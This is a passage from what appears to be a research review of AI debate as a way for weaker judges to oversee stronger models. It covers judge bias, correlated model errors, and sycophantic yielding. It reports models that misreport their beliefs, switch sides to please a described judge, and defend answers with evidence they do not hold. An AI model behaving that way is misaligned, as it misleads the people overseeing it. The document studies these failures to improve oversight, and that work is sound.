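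Another approach compares what a model reports with what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the reported probability reflects everything the model knows about the patient's condition, adding the diagnosis shouldn't improve predictions of whether the patient has it. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, adding the diagnosis did improve predictions, reducing error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. Yamin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated model could still pass this test by making its decisions fit its false reports.

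Herrmann and Levinstein would look inside the model instead. They propose four standards for an internal representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. The last requires that the model draw on the representation in producing its output. Researchers usually look for such representations with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. They typically train it on statements that people have already labeled true or false. For questions too hard for the supervisors, researchers would have to hope that a probe trained on easier material still worked.

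### Whether the belief survives a debate

An expert may sincerely hold an answer at the start and give it up when an opponent objects. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, distinguish the strength of a belief from its stability. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

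γ(P) = the share of statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, for which Pr(P | x) stays above the threshold for belief

They estimated these probabilities with probes in 12 models. Among beliefs of equal strength, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject.

Some models give way even when the challenger offers no evidence. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes conversations in which several models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends should trust each other. Some newer models held out longer, but the researchers still found ways to make models reverse or suspend basic commitments.

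The rules of a debate can hide a change of mind. Carro and colleagues told their debaters they could not concede, and Adhikari and Lapata prompted each expert to support the answer it has. If an expert changes its mind after the first round, it spends the second defending an answer it no longer believes, and the judge can't tell. Researchers could find out how often this happens by asking each expert for its answer again, in private, after the debate.

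A model can keep defending a false belief against an opponent. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models that had been taught false facts through training mostly kept them when a second model pointed out contradictions, while models given the false facts only in a prompt often abandoned them. A debate can therefore help show how deeply a model holds a belief, but not whether the belief is true.

### Choosing the side the judge will like

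After establishing what their models believed, Carro and colleagues tested whether the models would choose to defend those beliefs, and whether doing so helped them win. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most questions were moral, such as whether to look up answers during an online exam. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

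Before some debates and consultancies, the researchers let a model choose its side and gave it a description of the judge written to conflict with the model's established view. For instance, when a model had put duty above retribution, they described the judge as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice.

When the models were given a description of the judge, they often abandoned their own view for the one that judge seemed likely to favor, which they rarely did without a description. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. The described judge was fictional, since the actual judge never received the description and had instructions to be objective.

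A model's free choice of sides is therefore poor evidence of what it believes when it has been told to persuade a particular judge. This doesn't matter in Roger's open consultancy, which doesn't depend on sincerity, but it is a serious problem for belief-consistent debate. Researchers should record the expert's answer before mentioning a judge or a contest, then require the expert to defend that answer.

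### Winning with one's own view

To measure persuasiveness, Carro and colleagues had every pair of models debate all 145 questions, with each model arguing both sides. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. (They ran the debates in two speaking orders; the figures here come from the version in which both sides wrote at the same time.) They summarized the results with Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

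1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The o3 model had the highest rating, 111, and Gemini had the lowest, −88. The formula gives o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini, and o3 won 80% of their debates.

The researchers then treated each model as two players, one arguing for the model's prior view and the other arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their prior view. The same pattern held in consultancy, whether the model chose its side or the researchers assigned it.

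A second measure gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments in which the same debater argued for and against its prior view on a question, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the debater's own view higher for relevance, clarity and use of evidence, and in most settings it also rated them somewhat more attacking. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt that the comparison carries over to AI. An unpopular position may also simply need more explaining.

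### Did belief win the debates, or did the judge agree?

Carro and colleagues take the win rates as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge may have shared the debaters' views.

Across repeated trials of the same question, the judge picked the same side 77.7% of the time in consultancy and 84.5% to 85.9% of the time in debate, no matter who was arguing. A judge flipping coins would score about 64% in consultancy, with 8 verdicts per question, and about 61% or 58% in debate, with 12 or 24. These figures are above 50% because one side will usually come out ahead by chance in a small number of trials. The judge was far more consistent than chance, especially in debate, and the researchers conclude that its prior beliefs probably played a substantial role.

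A judge like this can make belief look persuasive even when it has no effect. Suppose the judge favors one side of each question and picks it 85% of the time, whatever the arguments. Suppose also that a debater's prior view matches the judge's favored side on 90% of questions. When the debater defends its own view, it wins

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%

of its debates. When it argues against its own view, it wins only 22%.

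Having the models swap sides doesn't solve this. It makes the comparison between o3 and Gemini fair, because neither model gets an easier set of positions. But if most models prefer the same side of a question, that side counts as "own view" almost every time, whichever model defends it. Any advantage that side has, whether because the judge likes it or because it is easier to defend, then looks like an effect of belief.

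The models probably shared many views. Two thirds of the original questions came from Scherrer and colleagues' survey, in which most of the 28 models tested chose the commonsense action when a scenario was clear-cut. Even on ambiguous scenarios, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed strongly with one another. Carro and colleagues took their debaters and judge from the same three companies, but never measured the judge's own views.

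GPT-5-chat's ratings make this explanation more plausible. The models won with their own views, but GPT-5-chat rated their arguments for those views as less clear and less relevant. If the models had won because they argued better for what they believed, those ratings should have been higher. The ratings covered single arguments rather than whole debates, so they may not reflect what made the exchange convincing, but they give no sign that belief improved the arguments.

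Sincere debaters may still have an advantage, but this experiment can't isolate it. A better test would use questions on which the debaters' prior views differ, so that a debater who believes a position could defend it in one debate and a debater who doesn't could defend it in another. The debaters would need to be equally skilled, and the researchers would need to measure the judge's view beforehand. The questions would also need right answers, because moral dilemmas can show whether belief makes a debater more persuasive but not whether it helps the judge find the truth.

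Questions about images would suit a test of whether believing an answer helps an expert argue for it, because a judge who can't see the image has little reason to favor either answer. Adhikari and Lapata never made their experts defend answers they hadn't given, so their results can't show whether belief helped.

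## Finding the questions on which the experts disagree

After each expert has given its answers, a simple comparison turns up the questions to debate. Adhikari and Lapata use this procedure:

1. Every expert answers every question in a test set.
2. A program takes two experts and compares their answers question by question.
3. Where the answers differ, it saves the question with the names of the two experts.
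4. It repeats this for every other pair, taking each pair only once.

Four experts make six pairs, and n experts make n(n − 1)/2. The questions saved for a pair are its disagreement set. All debates and consultancies use questions from these sets, and no step requires an answer key.

The comparison is easy because Adhikari and Lapata kept only questions with fixed options. With free-form answers, a program would need a rule for treating "one half" and "0.5" as the same answer. Two different answers might also both be acceptable, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) points out in its study of how to profile models for a particular application.

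The four experts are Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. They answered questions from the test sets MathVista (mathematics with figures), MMMU (college-level problems) and MME (yes-or-no questions about pictures).

| Test set | Questions | Fewest disagreements for a pair | Most disagreements for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 540 | 216 (40%), LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL | 326 (60%), Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL |
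| MMMU | 847 | 460 (54%), LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL | 535 (63%), Molmo-O and LLaVA-OneVision |
| MME | 2,374 | 621 (26%), Molmo-D and Qwen2.5-VL | 805 (34%), Molmo-O and LLaVA-OneVision |

Some of these disagreements may be noise, since each expert answered only once. Many also overlap, because several pairs can disagree on the same question. On a yes-or-no question, four experts who don't all agree must split three to one or two to two, which produces three or four disagreeing pairs. The 4,086 disagreements on MME therefore come from between 1,022 and 1,362 questions, and the results for the six pairs are far from independent.

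Weaker experts usually disagree more, because a question has one right answer and often several wrong ones. Suppose two experts are equally accurate, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options, they disagree on 35% of questions if each is right 80% of the time, and on 67% if each is right half the time. On yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match, they disagree on 32% and 50%, respectively.

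Molmo-O is the least accurate expert on all three test sets, and it has the most disagreements on MathVista and MMMU. On MME, though, LLaVA-OneVision has slightly more (2,138 against 2,132) despite being the second most accurate expert. Counting disagreements is therefore not a reliable way to identify the least accurate expert.

### How much a debate can add

Suppose the supervisor accepts every answer on which the two experts agree and leaves the rest to the judge. Let r be the share of all questions on which the experts agree and are right, d the share on which they disagree, and j the judge's accuracy on those disagreements. Then

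overall accuracy = r + dj

The supervisor could also skip the debate and always trust the stronger expert. If that expert is right on a share e of the disagreements, its overall accuracy is r + de. Debate therefore gains

d(j − e)

which is positive only if the judge does better on the disagreement set than the stronger expert does. Beating a coin flip isn't enough.

Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME make a good example, because when two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 670 questions, according to the printed labels on the paper's MME chart. That chart lists the experts in a different order from the charts for the other two test sets, and the usual order would give 708. The labels are probably right, since under the usual order Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate expert, would have the most disagreements.

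Qwen2.5-VL is right on 82.9% of the questions and Molmo-O on 70.1%, a lead of about 304 questions. The whole lead must come from the 670 disagreements, because where the experts agree they are either both right or both wrong. If exactly one expert is right in each disagreement, Qwen2.5-VL is right in about 487 of them and Molmo-O in about 183. Adhikari and Lapata don't report this split themselves.

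| Outcome on MME | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,481 | 62.4% |
| Only Qwen2.5-VL right | 487 | 20.5% |
| Only Molmo-O right | 183 | 7.7% |
| Both wrong, so no debate | 223 | 9.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL is right on 73% of the disagreements, so the judge must be right on more than 73% of them to improve on Qwen2.5-VL alone. A judge who was right on 80% would raise overall accuracy from 82.9% to 85.0%. A judge who chose between the experts at random would lower it to 76.5%, halfway between the two experts' accuracies.

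Even a perfect judge would reach only 90.6%, because neither expert argues for the right answer on the other 223 questions. Chen (2026) states the general rule in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* If a system always outputs one of its models' answers, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. In this example, Qwen2.5-VL makes about 406 mistakes, and debate could correct at most 183 of them.

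With more than two options, both experts can be wrong in different ways, so their accuracies and the number of disagreements no longer determine how often each is right when they disagree. The same two experts disagree on 515 MMMU questions, and Qwen2.5-VL answers about 71 more questions correctly overall. It could be right on as few as 71 of the 515 or as many as 293. A supervisor would need the correct answers to a sample of these questions to estimate the accuracy the judge has to beat. Chen's limit is also looser here, because Adhikari and Lapata's judge may reject both answers and choose a third.

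### Errors the experts share

If Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL made their mistakes independently, they would both be wrong on 29.9% × 17.1% = 5.1% of the MME questions, or about 121. The actual number is almost twice that. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates the two causes of shared error. If the experts' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

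share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from a tendency to fail on the same questions. For this pair, the terms are 5.1% and 4.3%, which implies a correlation of about 0.25.

A correlation like this can arise simply because some questions are hard for everyone. On a yes-or-no question, two experts who are both wrong give the same answer whatever the cause, so the supervisor sees no disagreement. With more options, the cause matters, because two experts guessing at a hard question will often choose different wrong answers and so trigger a debate, whereas two experts with the same misconception will choose the same wrong answer.

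Language models choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guesses. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

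As experts improve, they disagree less, and a growing share of their remaining mistakes may be ones that both make. This is a problem for a method meant to supervise increasingly capable models.

Models' errors can overlap heavily in specialized subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Models can also share errors on image questions, because they can answer from patterns learned in training without using the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) includes cases in which three independently trained vision-language models confidently gave the same wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. Two experts that shared such an error would never debate the question, even though looking at the picture might settle it.

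### Choosing the pair

Adhikari and Lapata chose experts of about the same size whose training differed, expecting their skills to complement one another. However, three of the four experts have a language model from the Qwen family. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports that Molmo-D contains Qwen2, while Molmo-O contains OLMo but has the same training data and recipe as Molmo-D. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) reports that LLaVA-OneVision also contains Qwen2 and that Qwen2.5-VL contains its successor.

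The calculation for Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL works for every pair on MME:

| Pair | Disagreements | Stronger expert right on these | Both wrong | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O and Molmo-D | 657 | 56% | 345 | 0.32 |
| Molmo-O and LLaVA-OneVision | 805 | 57% | 254 | 0.16 |
| Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL | 670 | 73% | 223 | 0.25 |
| Molmo-D and LLaVA-OneVision | 708 | 52% | 266 | 0.23 |
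| Molmo-D and Qwen2.5-VL | 621 | 69% | 211 | 0.26 |
| LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL | 625 | 66% | 192 | 0.23 |

The two Molmo models share the most errors, and their errors are the most strongly correlated. Sharing a Qwen language model seems to matter less. The three pairs that share one have correlations of 0.23 to 0.26, and Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL, which don't, have a correlation of 0.25. Six overlapping pairs on one test set can't establish much, but larger studies of vision-language models also find that related models tend to fail on the same questions. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 such models, including LLaVA-OneVision, several versions of Qwen2.5-VL and the successor to Molmo. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found the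 highest error correlations on MMMU between models with the same architecture. But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which used estimation questions, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others.

There is a theoretical reason to prefer experts that know different things. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, models a debate as a way to pool two models' knowledge. Let K be the score that the better model can reach alone, and η the value of what only the other model knows. The advantage of debate is then

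Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

If the two models know the same things, η is zero and debate adds nothing. With K = 0.8, an η of 0.1 adds only 0.006 and an η of 0.6 adds 0.2, so under this formula debate adds little unless the models' knowledge differs a lot. The formula gives an upper limit on what debate can add, because Young assumes that debate makes everything either model knows available. A blind judge who can't tell which description of a picture is accurate will get less.

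Diversity also matters less than accuracy in practice. Molmo-O and LLaVA-OneVision have the least correlated errors on MME, yet they share 254 errors, while LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL share 192 because Qwen2.5-VL makes fewer mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern across 15 language models that judged whether written claims were true. With one kind of probe, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher across families than within them. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so a supervisor would do better to measure particular pairs than to rely on model families.

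A large gap in accuracy causes a different problem. On yes-or-no questions, if the experts' accuracies differ by g, the stronger one is right on this share of the disagreements:

e = 1/2 + g/(2d)

When the experts are equally accurate, e is one half, and any judge who beats a coin flip improves on both. When g is as large as d, e is 1, so the weaker expert is never right when the two disagree, and a debate can only make the results worse. Adhikari and Lapata observe that results got worse for pairs with very different accuracies, such as Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME.

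LLaVA-OneVision is a better partner for Qwen2.5-VL on that test set than Molmo-O is. It correctly answers 214 of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL gets wrong, compared with 183 for Molmo-O, and the judge has to beat 66% with LLaVA-OneVision instead of 73% with Molmo-O.

An evenly matched pair isn't always a good choice either. Molmo-D and LLaVA-OneVision are so close in accuracy that a judge who is right on 53% of their disagreements beats both. But a supervisor who also has Qwen2.5-VL could get 82.9% of all questions right without any debate. To match that, the judge would have to be right on about 80% of the disagreements between the two weaker experts. A fair test should therefore compare the debate with the best expert available, whether or not that expert took part.

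### Checking the answers they agree on

A supervisor who holds debates only where the experts disagree treats their agreement as conclusive, although it is weak evidence that an answer is right. Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL, for example, agree on 1,704 MME questions, and about 13% of those answers are wrong.

The simplest remedy is to check a random sample of the agreed answers. A check of 100 would find about 13 errors and estimate the error rate to within about 7 percentage points. The supervisor would then know how far to trust agreement, but the check would correct very few errors. It also requires someone who can find the right answer, which for a photograph is anyone who can see. On questions too hard for any person to check, the supervisor could instead order one expert to argue against a random sample of agreed answers. This brings back assigned sides for the cases that a belief-consistent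 debate can't cover.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair claims so that exactly one of the two is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. For example, two models might both accept the false claim in ten pairs. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those pairs, the supervisor can be sure of six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model has rejected the true claim, so the supervisor has no proof of a shared error. When both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look exactly like correct ones. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues could certify between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the test set. The method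 works only for questions that have a strict opposite.

A supervisor with a limited budget can also try to check the most doubtful answers first. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) score a model's answer by how low a probability a second model assigns to each word when reading it. On a broad test of knowledge, a wrong answer got a higher score than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for a measure of the first model's uncertainty. In a debate, the model that reads the answers should probably be a third one, since an expert is unlikely to assign very low probabilities to the words of its own answer.

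Gorbett and colleagues instead trained a detector on the internal activity of both models. Of the 10% of agreed claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random sample. But the detector needed correct answers for training, and it did much worse on unfamiliar material. Using activity from both models worked no better than using activity from the better one alone.

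Adding a third expert is the most natural extension of the design, and the published counts show how many new debates this would create on MME. Of the 1,704 questions on which Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL agree, Molmo-D gives a different answer on 304 and LLaVA-OneVision on 380. The original pair's shared answer is wrong on only 223 of these questions, so at least 81 of the new debates with Molmo-D and at least 157 with LLaVA-OneVision would dispute a correct answer. Whether the new debates helped would depend on how well the judge could tell which objections were right.

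The supervisor shouldn't settle these cases by majority vote, because the third expert would always lose two to one and every error the other two shared would stand. Larger groups have the same weakness. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On one of Bugaud's test sets, a weighted vote rejected the best model's correct answer on 2.5% of questions.

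Each extra expert also adds less new information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of language models provides when its members make correlated errors. By its formula, two models are worth about 1.4 independent votes, three about 1.7 and nine about 2.2, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. Even in a large group, every model can fail on the same question. Chen gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, more than twice the number expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

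## Running the debate

Once two experts have given different answers, the debate itself is short. Adhikari and Lapata run it as follows:

1. Each expert writes a detailed description of the image for the judge.
2. In round one, each expert lists the features of the image that bear on the question, such as the position, color and size of the objects, and uses them to argue for its answer.
3. In round two, each expert reads round one, identifies where it agrees and disagrees with its opponent, answers each disagreement from what it sees in the image, and argues for its answer again.

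Let x stand for the question and the image, and t₍ₖ₋₁₎ for the transcript of all earlier rounds. Expert i's speech in round k is then

rₖ = Mᵢ(t₍ₖ₋₁₎, x)

The formula includes nothing from round k, so neither expert sees the other's speech until the round ends. The transcript also leaves out the two image descriptions, which go straight to the judge. An expert therefore can't object to a false description by its opponent, even though the judge uses the descriptions to check the arguments.

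The speeches are short, with experts averaging between 164 and 183 tokens (words or pieces of words) in round one and between 231 and 314 in round two. Adhikari and Lapata stop after two rounds because the experts can process only a limited amount of text at once. They note that summarizing the transcript would save room but would require more calls to the models and might lose details. They don't test whether a judge would do better with more rounds.

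### Where belief drops out

An expert's belief determines which questions it debates and which side it takes. After that, the procedure is the same as in an assigned-side debate. The prompts for both rounds refer to "the answer assigned to you", and neither lets the expert change it. In round two, an expert can agree with its opponent on some points, but it must end by supporting its own answer. The round-two prompt also ends with a leftover instruction to respond for round one only, which may confuse a small model.

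The prompt asks for observations that support the answer and explain it truthfully. An expert with the right answer can usually provide both. If the answer is wrong, accurate observations may count against it, and the expert then has to omit or misdescribe some of them to defend it.

### New Jersey and Georgia

The two Molmo models debated a question about the hospital-beds map, on which darker states have more beds. Their debate shows how far an expert's evidence can diverge from its answer. Adhikari and Lapata don't print the question, but the experts' conclusions suggest it was whether Georgia has a higher value than New Jersey.

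| | Answer | Darker state, round one | Darker state, round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater A | No | Georgia | New Jersey |
| Debater B | Yes | New Jersey | Georgia |

In round one, Debater A observed that Georgia was darker, inferred that it probably had more beds, and concluded that Georgia did not have the higher value. Debater B argued that New Jersey's value was higher. In round two, Debater B argued that New Jersey's value was not higher, because New Jersey was the lighter state, while Debater A now described New Jersey as "distinctly colored in a darker shade". On this reading of the question, each expert's evidence contradicted its own answer in round one. If the question was the other way around, the contradiction came in round two.

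Debater B's new observation may not have come from the map, because its second speech repeats four consecutive sentences from Debater A's first speech almost word for word, including the one about Georgia's darker shade. Debater B also repeats its own earlier point that the Northeast has greater healthcare needs and so tends to have more beds. That point is background knowledge and supports the opposite conclusion. Neither debater mentioned the other in round two, although the prompt instructed them to identify their disagreements and rebut them.

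So an expert can sincerely give an answer and then defend it with evidence it doesn't believe or has no stable view about, and nothing in the procedure prevents this. This matters most when the judge is blind, because a judge who can't see the map learns nothing from the word "no" and depends entirely on what the experts report. This debate is the only full transcript in the paper, so it can't show how often this happens.

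### Giving way under pressure

Debater B may have been influenced by its opponent, as there is plenty of evidence that models give way when someone contradicts them. The closest evidence to this case comes from *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026). They gave five models 462 questions about pictures, kept those that each model answered correctly, and then had a user assert a wrong answer. When the user did this after the model had already answered, the models switched to the wrong answer between 11% (Grok 4.2) and 54% (Mistral Small 4) of the time on average. A flat assertion changed the models' answers more often than claims of authority or expressions of confidence did.

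Islam and colleagues also looked for where each model's reasoning first went wrong. On questions about clock faces, the first error was most often in the model's description of what the clock showed. They call this part of the analysis exploratory because people agreed less about where the reasoning went wrong than about whether it did. The reasoning and the answer nearly always changed together. In Adhikari and Lapata's debates, the models can't change their answers, so pressure from the opponent can affect only the evidence they give.

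Small open models are probably among the more likely to give way to an opponent, and all of Adhikari and Lapata's experts are open models. Rabby (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, tested 13 models on moral judgments about images by disagreeing with them once and offering no new evidence. Average rates of giving way were 33.5% to 42.9% for open models and 7.3% to 16.4% for proprietary ones. Models trained to please users may, however, resist an opponent more firmly than they resist a user.

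Opponents in a debate also give reasons, and even bad reasons add to the pressure to switch answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o read another agent's message supporting a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 64.4% of the time when the message only stated it, 78.2% when the message included invalid reasoning, and 87.0% when the reasoning was wrong but specific to the question. The researchers had selected cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to sway, so the increases are more informative than the rates themselves.

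*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. In one of the group debates in *SLMJury* (2026), a small model with the right verdict read two arguments against it and gave it up in 35% to 40% of the cases that began with a disagreement. Two-expert debates put less pressure on each expert, which may be why the pair in *CRAwDAD* changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Those were strong reasoning models, though, and *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) suggests that weaker models are worse at assessing other agents' opinions.

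### Checking the evidence

The simplest check is to compare an expert's observations across rounds, which anyone can do without seeing the image. Adhikari and Lapata include a version of this check in their instructions to the judge, which must give a low score to any observation that conflicts with another from the same debater. If the judge had applied this rule strictly to the hospital-beds debate, it would have marked down every claim about which state was darker and had no basis for a decision. They don't print the judge's verdict in that debate.

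Ideally, the supervisor would make this comparison before the judge reads anything. If an expert contradicts itself, the supervisor can ask it several times, in fresh conversations that don't mention a debate, which of the two states is darker. The supervisor could also collect answers to such narrow questions before round one and flag any later claim that differs from them. Both checks test an expert's evidence with the methods used to establish its answer. They won't catch an expert that misreads the map the same way every time.

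Asking the experts for their answers again after the debate requires a control group, because models change their answers when asked twice even if nobody has argued with them. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven language models judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then after reading one another's verdicts and reasons. One round raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2% but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the models instead reconsidered without seeing one another's views, the rise in unanimity was 79.6% as large. To measure how often an opponent changed an expert's mind, a supervisor should therefore also ask the expert similar questions twice with no debate in between.

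Asking how sure the expert is won't reveal which changes were mistakes. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that abandoned a correct answer gave the new, wrong one an average probability of 0.92. A new answer also doesn't prove that the old belief is gone. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested models on questions that require an intermediate fact, such as which country a city is in. Models that yielded to a majority still internally represented the fact behind their original answer. So it makes sense to ask the expert about the evidence as well as the answer.

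### Should experts be able to concede?

It seems perverse to make an expert keep defending an answer after it has changed its mind. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this with letting experts switch answers. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two experts had given different answers and exactly one was right. In one format, a belief-consistent debate, each expert had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the other, the experts looked for the crux of their disagreement together, and either could adopt the other's answer after each exchange. The judges were weak models that could read the questions but answered only about 20% of them correctly on their own.

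Judges were right 49.2% of the time after the debates and 62.1% after the discussions with concessions. Letting experts concede may explain the gap, but the formats also differed in tone and purpose. Judges who read separate arguments from the two experts, with no exchange between them, were right 57.0% of the time, more often than after the debates. The better expert in each pair was right 64.6% of the time, so on average a supervisor who knew which expert was better could have skipped the discussion and accepted that expert's answer.

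The judges had little to do with the result of the discussions. The experts reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. What mattered was whether the right expert had persuaded the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer at each turn, from which one can work out how much its concessions mean:

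| Expert | Gives up a wrong answer | Gives up a right answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% | 1.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% | 1.8 |

The ratio is the factor by which a concession should raise the odds that the expert's answer was wrong. If the odds were even beforehand, a concession from Kimi K2 Thinking would raise the probability that it had been wrong from 50% to about 64%. A concession from GPT-4o would leave that probability at about 50%, because GPT-4o switched to its opponent's answer almost every time, whether or not it should have. The two pairs' results fit this pattern. Discussion between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking led judges to the right answer 67.6% of the time, slightly more often than the better expert alone. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 56.5%, well below the better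 expert's 64.4%.

Concessions also remove the disagreement that brought the question to the judge. Before Shu's models saw one another's views, at least one had dissented from about two thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts. After three rounds, every wrong verdict was unanimous. When models defend only answers they believe, disagreement is the supervisor's only sign of a possible mistake, and a blind judge has no independent way to question an answer both debaters accept.

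Allowing concessions therefore makes the most sense when experts give up wrong answers much more readily than right ones, and the least when they give in to any opponent. A supervisor can measure how readily they give up each kind on questions with known answers. Until that is done, it is safer to keep the answers fixed during the debate, ask each expert privately afterward whether it has changed its mind, and record the new answer beside the old one. If the experts are rewarded for winning, the supervisor shouldn't count on concessions anyway, since each one means a loss.

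### Who speaks last

Experts can speak simultaneously, as Adhikari and Lapata's do, or in sequence, with the second speaker reading the first speaker's argument before replying. Sequential debate looks more natural but is less fair, because in a two-round debate the second speaker can answer both of its opponent's speeches, while the first speaker can answer only its opponent's opening speech.

Carro and colleagues (2025) compared sequential and simultaneous debates on questions without a right answer. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates and took turns opening, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if the order gave no advantage. The second speaker won significantly more than that in five of the six pairs, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The format also affected the rankings, with GPT-4o last in sequential debates and Gemini last in simultaneous ones.

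Some of this advantage may come from how sides were chosen rather than from speaking last. In the sequential debates, the first speaker chose its side and often gave up its own view to suit the fictional judge. If the real judge shared the view it gave up, the second speaker was left with the easier side. Carro and colleagues had each model open half the debates, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the model that opened was always the one that chose.

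Simultaneous turns are still the better choice because they give both experts the same chances to reply, which is why Carro and colleagues used them in their 2026 study. Neither speech in a round depends on the other, so researchers can also show the judge the same debate with the speeches in either order and see whether the verdict changes. Swapping the speeches in a sequential debate would make it incoherent. Jiang and colleagues judged each debate in both orders and averaged the results. Adhikari and Lapata don't report doing this, so some of their verdicts may depend on which expert the judge read first.

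### How many rounds

When experts can change their answers, extra rounds mostly reinforce whatever agreement has already formed. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of three agents for up to twelve rounds and found that changes of answer soon became rare. Groups that started split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Shu also found that nearly all convergence came in the first round.

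When the answers are fixed, another round can only let the experts respond to each other. In a simultaneous debate, nobody can answer the speeches in the final round, which make up half the transcript when there are two rounds. Both reversals in the hospital-beds debate came in that round, so the experts would have needed a third round to point out each other's contradictions.

The experts might not have used a third round to answer each other, given that neither had done so in round two. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable effect from removing rebuttals in their proposer-critic debates. Before adding a third round, a supervisor should read some transcripts to check whether the experts answer each other in the second. If they don't, the supervisor could first try more specific instructions, such as telling each expert to quote one of the opponent's claims and check it against the image.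 This would take less compute than another round.

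## Judging without seeing the evidence or knowing the speakers

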